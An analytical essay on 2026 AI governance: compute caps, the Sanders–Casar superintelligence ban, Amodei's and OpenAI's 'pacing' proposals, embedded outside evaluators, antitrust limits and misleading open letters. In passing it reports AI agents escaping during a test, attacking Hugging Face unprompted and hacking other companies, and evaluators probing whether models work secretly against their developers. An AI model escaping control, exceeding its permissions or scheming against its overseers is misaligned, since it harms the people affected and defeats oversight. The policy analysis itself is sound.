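A poll, a referendum, an act of Congress or a vote of the world's governments could each count as a measure of buy-in. Local votes can mislead, though. According to Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, about 33 of some 45 local ballot measures on data centres in November 2026 passed as restrictions, but voters were mostly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. These results don't establish what voters think about superintelligence.

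### Three possible rules

A legislature could write the prohibition as a cap on the computing power used in training, a ban on systems above some level of ability, or a halt to all frontier training.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, chose the cap. Under their proposed agreement, nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, while smaller ones would need neither. People could keep using existing AI systems. By the paper's figures, DeepSeek-R1, a model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so repeating that work would take four times the cap but fall far below the 10²⁶ threshold in California's SB 53.

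The proposed agreement sets a low cap on training computation because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and its proponents think a cap that is too high would do far more damage than one that is too low. The cap would also become less effective over time, since better algorithms let developers build more capable models with the same amount of computation, so the agreement would restrict some research too.

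Governments would enforce the cap by finding and tracking AI chips. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. (Sixteen H100s cost about half a million dollars in 2025.) A rough calculation shows why such a small number might work. If each chip manages $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, the time that 16 of them need to reach the cap is

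$$\frac{10^{24}}{16 \times 4 \times 10^{14}} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{8} \text{ seconds},$$

or about five years. The same chips would pass the 10²² threshold in 18 days, though, so a small group could still do some work that needed approval without asking for it.

A ban based on ability stays closer to the statement's wording, but a regulator can test a system only after someone has trained it, and by then the prohibited system may already exist. The regulator could instead forecast a system's abilities from smaller models, but the forecasts would sometimes be wrong.

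A halt to frontier training would be the simplest prohibition to announce, but its drafters would still have to say whether "frontier" means the best current model or a fixed level. If it means the best current model, the company in second place could keep training until it caught up.

| Who | Cap at 10²⁴ operations | Ban on AI that meets the preamble's definition | Halt to frontier training |
|---|---|---|---|
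| A leading company training its next general model | Bound | Bound only if the model might qualify | Bound |
| A small developer repeating a run the size of DeepSeek-R1's | Bound | Free | Free, unless the fixed level is low |
| A drug company training a very large model of proteins | Bound above the cap | Free | Probably free |
| A company that gives an existing model better software | Free, unless the limits on research apply | Bound if the result might qualify | Free, unless the halt covers more than training |

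The cap would frustrate signatories who want powerful new tools for medicine, if building those tools took more computation than it allows. The ban based on ability would suit them much better, but it gives the least protection to anyone who expects the dangerous step to come without warning. None of the three would do much to address Gordon-Levitt's concern, because a company can aim a chatbot at children without training a new model.

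### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The bill combines elements of all three rules. It would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines by ability, and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Landes reports that the pause would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. It would not cover a model the size of DeepSeek-R1.

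The sponsors' description of superintelligence narrowed within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a 3 September summary from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, covers AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The 23 September press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". Both also include AI capable of disempowering humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

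Suppose a system is exactly as good as a competent accountant, translator and programmer. It might fall under the September summary's "match or exceed", but not under the press release's "exceeds". The press release still describes something well short of the statement's superintelligence, since a system could surpass people in most domains and remain hopeless in the rest. Neither description makes clear whether the comparison is with an average person or the best one. (A court would go by the bill's full text, not by its sponsors' summaries.)

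Casar also drew attention to a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists several of these, including the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they would ban. The objection has some merit, since the press release claims that existing models can hack into computers, create new viruses and automate research into smarter AI. However, the sponsors also want the new department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that some existing models could stay in use after changes, depending largely on how the department used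 that power.

Developers of advanced AI would have to submit plans before starting work and get approval before releasing a system to the public. The department would monitor systems throughout their existence, with advice from a board of scientists, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve permanently.

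The bill has no direct counterpart to the statement's two conditions. Scientists would advise the department on rules for advanced AI, but their agreement would not end the ban on superintelligence. The public would have a say only through Congress, which would have to pass another law to lift the ban. A signatory who, like Bengio, hopes to reach superintelligence safely one day would, by backing the bill, support a stricter ban than the statement calls for, though Moore might prefer the bill.

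Senator Josh Hawley's S. 2938 defines an advanced AI system as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the figure for the Sanders–Casar pause. According to CongressDocket, an unofficial guide to legislation, the bill's definition of superintelligence includes long-term autonomous operation, which the Sanders–Casar summaries do not mention. *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* (Raus, 2026) reports that the British MP Alex Sobel has proposed a ban similar to Sanders's, with support from the campaign group ControlAI.

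After the November elections, the two versions of the Sanders–Casar bill, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, were still in committee. They will lapse when this Congress ends in January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Trump told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence". Casar renewed his call for a ban on 30 November, according to Common Dreams. The same day, Amodei rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

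### Where the signatories stand on the bill

There is too little evidence to show how the statement's signatories have divided. The bill's known supporters include several employees of AI companies. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes two of them, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI and Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind. Scholz, who was not speaking for his employer, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path. Their support doesn't show what the scientists, clergy and politicians who signed the 2025 statement think.

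Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Bannon and Sanders both oppose data centres, but this does not mean Bannon endorses a new federal department with power over a whole industry. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman who signed the statement, would have to vote on the bill if it reached the House floor. When he signed, he said only that developers and policymakers "must consider the potential danger".

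The more informative reactions came from two people who share some of the signatories' concerns. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had signed the 2023 pause letter, opposed the bill the day it was announced. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepts that the country needs an AI agency and may need a temporary pause, perhaps for years, but thinks a permanent, unilateral ban goes too far. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who had already called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi Jinping, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach", Roll Call reported.

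Marcus and Steinhauser could probably both support a sentence saying that nobody should build uncontrollable AI. But Marcus objects to how long the bill's ban lasts and how few countries it covers, and the statement doesn't specify which countries a ban should cover. If signatories divide over the bill, its permanence and reach are likely points of disagreement.

Sanders had earlier used the statement to support a different remedy, a moratorium on data centres. His draft bill from March 2026 quotes the statement in its findings and names Hinton and Bengio (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, 2026). A person can oppose superintelligence and still want more data centres for hospitals or weather forecasting, so Hinton's and Bengio's signatures are poor evidence that they supported the moratorium.

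### Does the vagueness hide a powerful authority?

Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House earlier in 2025, called the statement counterproductive and silly. In Zvi's account, Ball argued that any workable version "would not feel nice to sign". He reasoned that a ban would need global coordination, because otherwise someone would build superintelligence soon after it became possible, but that this coordination might create what Zvi summarises as a "global organization with essentially unchecked power". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, agreed with Ball.

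Ball also objected to the condition about safety. He said he would have kept quiet if the statement had only declared that nobody should ever build superintelligence. But he worried about a ban that lasts until someone proves the technology safe, because he could not see how existing research could continue under it. Researchers may need to experiment on fairly capable systems to learn whether more capable ones would be safe, and a broad ban on "development" could forbid those experiments.

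The blogger Scott Alexander replied that a vague statement of intent can come first, because it lets people see that many others share their concern, and they can then work out specific plans. He also asked why the arrangement Ball feared would be worse than doing nothing. Tegmark's comparison with child labour similarly suggests that the details can come later, although Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to carry out. Another participant, whom Zvi calls Simeon, observed that governments already ban technologies they consider unsafe without creating a centralised power.

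The bill supports Ball on one point, because its sponsors could not write a ban without giving somebody a great deal of authority. The department they propose could stop a company's work before it began, and anyone who signed the 2025 sentence expecting a mild safety standard might be surprised by the 20-year prison terms. But the department would be far from an unchecked global power, since Congress would create it and could abolish it, and people could challenge its decisions in court. Governments already make drug companies prove that a medicine is safe before they sell it. The bill goes further, mainly because it would also control development.

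Alexander's reply also looks better than it did in 2025, since a detailed bill followed the statement within a year, though that doesn't show that the statement caused it. Sanders and Casar gave recent incidents as a reason for acting, including the escape of OpenAI's agents during a test in July 2026, and they might have written the same bill without the statement.

Ball's objection is much stronger against the bill's international provisions. They would make it US policy to seek agreements with other countries and to use export controls, but they leave the terms of those agreements for later. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If they are right, the domestic ban would achieve little by itself, and its success would depend mostly on an agreement that Congress has not seen.

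Their own draft would put an Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, in charge of the agreement. Intelligence agencies would help to find chips, inspectors would have continuing physical access to them, and reluctant countries could face sanctions. The researchers concede that this creates "some pathways for authoritarian risk", though they think the present course is riskier. They can openly describe the authority that Ball warned about because they are not asking Bannon, Rice and Prince Harry to sign the same document. A coalition that wants a worldwide prohibition would eventually have to ask its members whether they accept inspectors and a council led by Washington and Beijing. Tristan Harris, a signatory who campaigns on the effects of technology, hopes that both governments are listening, so he might accept such a council. A signatory who distrusts world government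 might prefer to risk superintelligence.

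## What have the supporters of "pacing the frontier" agreed to?

Most campaigners for a prohibition on superintelligence work outside the AI companies. A milder phrase caught on inside the companies in the second half of 2026. In July, employees asked for tools to "deliberately pace" AI development. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic used the same phrase to call for a slowdown, and rival chief executives quickly said they agreed. Anthropic and OpenAI both published more detailed proposals on 30 November, which differ more than the executives' agreement in September had suggested.

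### From tools to a slowdown

The employees wanted the government's help because no company or country wants to slow down alone. *Pacing the Frontier* left open whether anyone should slow down at all, so people from competing companies could sign it, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. Signatories had different reasons for supporting it. Christian Ryan of Anthropic, who is not American, thought a US-supported effort was essential to "the liberties of the free world", while Edward Hughes of Inherent wanted time to understand how AI was changing society.

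The government could turn the letter into policy without committing anyone to a slowdown. Fist, Khan and colleagues are not sure that pacing would do more good than harm, and they also want to extend the American lead over China. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they recommend that the government first define the point at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If companies passed that point, the government would encourage them to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work, or to spreading the benefits of existing AI.

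On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on companies to improve their models more slowly. He argued that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and could advance faster than people's ability to control it. He also cited a July attack by OpenAI's agents, which nobody had asked them to carry out, on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. He had seen little sense in the pause proposals of 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but he now thought an extra year or two of research on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

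His plan had three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators "employee-like access", companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. He added that pacing did not mean halting the training of new models.

### What the other executives endorsed

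Sam Altman wrote the same day that he agreed about pacing and that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Altman had already suggested in late July that developers might need to slow down voluntarily, according to AFP's report in Khaleej Times, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman say they agree with Anthropic CEO* (2026).

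Two days later, Altman explained that he wanted progress to be slower than it could be, because monitoring AI and making a documented case for its safety take time and money (Exame, *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança*, 2026). He thought companies should first do what they could by themselves and would need governments mainly for international coordination. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also voiced support. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta saw no need for an industry-wide slowdown.

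Musk soon added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Observer's opinion article *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) recommends a similar approach, comparing AI models to new medicines, which companies may develop freely but must test before selling. It also mentions a concern in China that the American executives were coordinating to stop Chinese companies from catching up.

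| Reading of "pacing" | What would happen next | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Build the ability to slow down | Governments support tools for measuring and limiting automated AI research | Signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*; Fist and colleagues |
| Slow capability research | Companies improve models more slowly than they could | Amodei; Altman in September |
| Slow releases only | Companies keep developing but wait longer before they sell new models | Observer; Musk, at least as a forecast |
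| Cap how far AI may exceed people | Companies stop at a limit and raise it as their safeguards improve | Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, from 30 November |
| Restrict a rival state | China gets fewer advanced chips and falls further behind | Chinese critics, as their account of what the Americans want |

Suppose a company finishes a model that is unusually good at AI research. If pacing applies only to releases, the company can immediately use the model internally to develop its successor. Amodei worries about this kind of use. Someone who wants to slow only releases can therefore agree with the title of his essay while rejecting much of its argument.

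What Amodei wrote partly supports the Chinese reading. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him as wanting to "keep democracies’ AI lead over autocracies as large as possible". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he backed restrictions on sending chips and chipmaking equipment to China. He reasoned that American companies can safely slow down only if nobody is close behind them. His third step would require cooperation from the government whose chip supply he wants to restrict. However, Altman's and Musk's first replies did not mention chips, so they are not evidence of a joint plan against China.

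In September, then, the clearest act on which Amodei and Altman agreed was to let independent evaluators into their companies.

### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed a second open text, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* lists the companies as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Their commitments covered internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, although Trump called it "morally binding".

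A company could keep all of these commitments without slowing down. That probably made the accord easier to sign for people who disliked pacing, such as Zuckerberg and Trump. The term "external auditor" is also broad enough to cover both a team that works inside a company for a year and a firm that reads selected documents for a week.

Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force", but this does not settle what an auditor must be allowed to see. The clearest follow-up came from OpenAI, which cited the accord when it announced four outside assessors in November (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

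### What "employee-like access" became

The commitment to evaluators is the first pacing commitment that companies have had to put into practice. Amodei wanted the evaluators to check whether a company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. He called this the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down.

"Employee-like" access can mean many things, since an engineer who trains models and a lawyer who reviews contracts are both employees. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, proposed a more exact standard in October. Its evaluators would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

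Anthropic gave six METR employees access that month. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms of that access. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the terms for Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's four assessors.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people; Anthropic has promised evaluators permanent access | Six people for four months |
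| Access | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can speak to |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
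| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly | OpenAI can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

OpenAI's other three assessors have different terms. METR will study alignment and monitoring, focusing on the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI acknowledged that this would be less extensive than METR's own proposal. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, drawing on models, documents and researchers that the company has approved in advance. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly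 for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation would not give OpenAI so much control over what the assessors examine. (The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) Zvi welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act without being forced to, but he judged that the terms fell short of Altman's promise of 12 September. He also noticed that OpenAI's announcement cited the White House accord, not that promise. The accord commits OpenAI to less, so the company may well be keeping it while breaking Altman's promise.

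Anthropic has come closer to its promise, though Zvi doubts that even its evaluators have full employee-like access. The company withholds model architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access than METR does. SecureBio, which is reviewing a chapter on biological and chemical weapons, needs the company's permission to publish. Shortly before the METR agreement, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish. Both companies also choose their own evaluators.

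A small team may be unable to use even very good access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside banks, but Krell replied that large banks get whole teams of them. His warning gets some support from an investigation of the Hugging Face attack, in which three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. The agents' reports were often wrong or overconfident.

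These criticisms mostly concern the terms of access, and the published findings may turn out better or worse than the terms suggest. In November, METR did publish a result that was awkward for Anthropic. It found that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, which does not suggest that the company was slowing down.

### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law for frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the details of its five principles:

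- Companies would assess the risks of a frontier model whenever they began to train it or use it internally, as well as before release. They would also have to report serious incidents.

- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control. Regulators could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

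- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.

- A company would have to wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to develop its successors. It could still use the model for safety work.

- Regulators would block the training or deployment of models beyond certain levels of ability unless safety had improved to match. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power.

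The last principle most directly turns "pacing" into a rule, but Amodei proposed no values for the thresholds. He would leave them to a qualified agency, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government office. CAISI could not do this job with its existing powers. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July that no company had to follow CAISI's advice and that the Trump administration had stopped it from publishing its assessments of models. CAISI's British counterpart had almost six times as much money.

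The fourth principle has numbers, but drafters would still have to define "much more capable". Otherwise, a company might avoid the wait by making several small improvements to a model instead of one large one.

### How much would a waiting period slow a company?

Anthropic has adopted its own, shorter wait of 14 days between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it for research on more capable models, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

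The effect of a wait depends on how much the new model speeds up research, because the company can go on using the old model in the meantime. Suppose the new model lets researchers work $s$ times as fast as the old one does. If the rest of the work would take longer than the wait, a wait of $w$ days delays the next model by

$$d = w\left(1 - \frac{1}{s}\right)$$

days. If research goes a quarter faster with the new model, Anthropic's 14 days cost it about 3 days, and the proposed 60 to 90 days would cost 12 to 18. If the new model doubles the speed, the delays are 7 days and 30 to 45 days.

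The rule therefore has little effect when each model is only slightly better at research than the last, and more effect when progress accelerates. This suits Amodei, who wants to prevent recursive self-improvement from running out of control without stopping ordinary progress. But a 14-day wait cannot delay the next model by more than 14 days, however capable the new model is. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

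Anthropic has lost more time to its other measure, postponing the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moving staff to security and monitoring. Amodei said the company had used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He described Anthropic's voluntary measures as experiments, so the company has not promised to repeat them.

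In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had objected in September to trusting Amodei with such decisions. He thought Anthropic was winning the AI race, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that kept every company in its current position would benefit the leader. The six-week delay does not fit this suspicion well, since Anthropic's competitors had not agreed to wait. However, outsiders must rely mostly on the company's own account of when it would otherwise have started.

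### OpenAI's limit relative to people

Altman and Brockman published their proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. They want "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits could rise as safety techniques improved and as people became more capable. Companies would also have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds.

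The argument for a limit relative to people goes beyond Amodei's case for more time. Altman and Brockman think people might be unable to control a system far beyond their understanding, even if it were perfectly aligned. In an interview covered in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, they also rejected gradually handing control to AI.

They suggest measuring progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to the word that actually comes next at position $i$, its perplexity over $N$ words is

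$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

A model that gives every correct word (in practice, usually part of a word) a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and a better model has a lower score. Companies would need to test their models on the same text, because some texts are easier to predict than others. Perplexity also does not directly measure how far a model is from human ability, since a good scientist can be poor at guessing the next word. OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other tests, but it has not set a limit. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" and said the details would matter a lot.

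The post gives government no role. Altman and Brockman mention that countries have a stake in powerful AI and leave the question of how far AI should exceed people to "society", but they name no law or regulator. Altman had expressed support for a federal framework in September, so the omission doesn't mean they oppose regulation.

| Question | Amodei's outline | Altman and Brockman's post |
|---|---|---|
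| What must a company show to pass a threshold? | That safety has improved as much as ability | That its safeguards are sufficient; at first, that people can monitor the model |
| Who sets the thresholds? | A qualified agency | Nobody named; developers would share standards |
| Is there a limit relative to people? | Not among the five principles | Yes, and it can rise |
| Is there a wait before a new model helps build the next? | 60 to 90 days at first | None mentioned |
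| Would it be law? | Yes | Not stated |

Both companies would hold back a model that reached a threshold until its developer had shown that the safeguards were good enough. This comes close to what Sunstein describes, in which people agree on an act for different reasons. But neither company has said where the first threshold should be, so nobody can yet tell whether they would hold back the same model.

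### Agreements between competitors

If companies set the thresholds themselves, they might break US antitrust law. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to competitors who agree to limit what they produce. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed not to train a more capable model before June, a customer could argue that they had conspired to withhold a better product.

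A concern for safety might not be a sufficient antitrust defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that such competition would lead to dangerous construction, but the Court rejected the defence that competition itself was harmful. Antitrust officials also have reason to distrust agreements about the pace of technology. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American car makers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and the companies settled without a trial.

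Other kinds of pacing carry less legal risk. A company can postpone its own model, as Anthropic did, and competitors can generally ask the government for a law together. Courts usually weigh the benefits of common safety standards against the harm to competition. A law that made every company wait would largely avoid the problem, because the companies would not need an agreement with each other. Congress could also exempt particular agreements from antitrust law, as it did for certain government-sponsored agreements in the Defense Production Act of 1950.

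The absence of government from OpenAI's post is therefore a practical weakness. Altman and Brockman want shared standards so that cautious companies don't lose business to careless ones. Publishing a common measure of progress is probably fairly safe legally, but a private agreement to stop at a given level of ability could be the hardest kind to defend in court.

### From proposals to a law

Congress could supply the authority the companies lack, but probably not soon. Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats from January, and supporters of a bill usually need 60 votes to end debate. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks an AI bill might get them. But Trump opposes pacing and could veto the bill. Overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, where Democrats have at least 250 seats. Wiblin expects an easier path for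 narrower measures, such as protecting AI models from theft and possibly making companies report incidents to Congress. Those measures could attract people who oppose a slowdown, much as the accord did.

Amodei wants any federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed, so on preemption he is closer to the safety groups than to companies that want a single national standard. His outline falls well short of the ban that Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders want. Casar responded to the outline by saying "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026).

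It is too early to judge how far the companies will follow their own proposals. Anthropic may start training its next model in January or extend the delay, and the 14-day wait will apply only once a new model is ready. Apollo should finish its four months at OpenAI in 2027. Its reports should show whether the limits on access kept it from answering its main questions, such as whether OpenAI's training had encouraged models to work secretly against their developers.

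Supporters of pacing also have not settled whether they would prefer a complete pause if everyone took part. Zvi, in his reply to the second essay, asks Amodei to answer this directly. Amodei rejects a pause because authoritarian states might build AI first, because AI has great benefits, and because he believes companies can build it safely. Only the first reason would disappear if China also agreed to stop. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote in July that humanity must slow the race to survive, might take such an agreement as a chance to stop, while Amodei might still want to keep building.

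## Does a deliberately open statement mislead its readers?

Leo Gao and Dario Amodei both signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. Anyone who saw only their names under the same request could easily have concluded that they wanted the same thing. Some reporters covering the letter read more into it than its signatories had agreed on.

### How reporters read the letters

Gold (2026) opened a CNN wire story, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, by saying that top staff had "urged the US government to slow the pace" of AI development. In the next sentence, Gold correctly explained that the signatories had asked only for tools that would make slowing down possible. Other reporters described the request accurately from the start. Stan (2026), for example, wrote in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the signatories wanted "a way to slow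 AI down".

Experts also differed over what the signatures meant. In Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Tyler Johnston, who runs an AI watchdog group, saw a "strong consensus" across rival companies. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause". That may be true of most of them, but it hardly fits Gao or Micah Carroll of OpenAI, who wrote beside his signature that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

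A list of names also doesn't show how many people didn't sign. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a rough count by Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn. About 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Many of the others may have agreed with the letter or never seen it, and senior people signed at a higher rate. Still, readers of CNN's headline about "employees at the world's biggest AI companies" would probably have guessed a larger share.

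The earlier statements were treated similarly. In 2023 Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning* reported that the signatories of the one-sentence statement had proclaimed an "extinction crisis", a phrase the statement does not contain. Zvi regrets welcoming the pause letter, because opponents have used it for years to claim that anyone who worries about advanced AI must have wanted a pause in 2023. In September 2026, TheWrap's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* counted Musk, who had written "Dario is right", among three chief executives calling for a global slowdown.

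### Misleading people without lying

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute suspects that some of this is intentional. The signatories of the July letter wrote that society might need time to "address emerging risks". In comments that Zvi reprints, Soares argues that the phrase does double duty. Readers are supposed to think of today's models, which sometimes break out of tests and hack other companies, while signatories can use it to mean machines that replace humanity. Zvi, who endorsed the letter, replied that the wording is "maximally ambiguous on purpose" and that this was the right choice. (Neither man describes himself as one of its drafters, so both may be guessing.)

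The philosopher Jennifer Saul (2021), in *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood*, defines a lie as a statement the speaker knows to be false and makes in order to deceive. A deliberately misleading statement is true, but the speaker uses it to give the audience a false belief. For example, someone who wants to pass for an expert on statistics could lie by claiming to be one, or mislead people by truthfully mentioning that she has appeared on a United Nations Statistical Commission panel.

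Most people think misleading someone is less bad than lying to them. Saul (2012), in *Just go ahead and lie*, argues that it is no better if all else is equal, except in a few special contexts. As Webber (2023) summarises her reasoning, the two need not differ in intention or outcome, or even much in means. If Saul is right, the organisers of an open letter can't excuse a false impression they meant to create by pointing out that every word of the letter is true.

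Webber himself defended the ordinary view in 2013, arguing that a liar damages our trust in everything she asserts, whereas someone who misleads damages only our trust in what she implies. Losing that second kind of trust would still hurt the organisers of an open letter, because much of the value of their list of signatories lies in what readers infer from it.

By Saul's definition, though, an organiser deliberately misleads only if she wants readers to believe something false. Choosing words that people with different views can sign is not enough. Leaving the disagreement out of the statement seems honest if the signatories know that they disagree and somebody tells the public. The organiser misleads people if she knows that the signatories interpret the statement differently but lets them or its readers think that they all agree on what it means.

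By this standard, the organisers of the 2023 sentence did fairly well. On the day they published it, Hendrycks told the New York Times that the signatories might disagree about the risks and the remedies. The Center for AI Safety also described a modest aim beside the statement, which was to "open up discussion" and show that a growing number of experts took some of the most severe risks seriously.

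The Center for AI Safety was less careful in its press release, which announced a "historic coalition" that was "establishing" the risk of extinction as one of the world's most important problems. Someone who read only the press release would have wrongly concluded that Schneier, who signed the statement, believed in that risk. The staff may not have known his opinion when they wrote it, so the charge of what Saul calls negligent misleading fits best, which means speaking without enough care about what the audience is likely to conclude.

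CNN's opening line was a different kind of error, a false claim by someone whose job includes checking. Saul would not blame the signatories for it, but she thinks experts sometimes have a duty to step in when others misuse their words. Her example is Walter Mebane, a political scientist who wrote in 2006 that a test based on the distribution of digits in vote counts was worth taking seriously as a way to detect fraud. When people used a crude version of the test in 2020 to claim that Joe Biden had stolen the election, he quickly published a correction.

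Organisers of open letters could do the same. The Future of Life Institute came close with the answers it published nine days after the pause letter. For the July letter, the obvious candidates would be Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, two non-profits that helped organise it. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* names both, but makes the same mistake as CNN by describing the letter as a call for the government to slow AI down.

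### What surveys and experiments show

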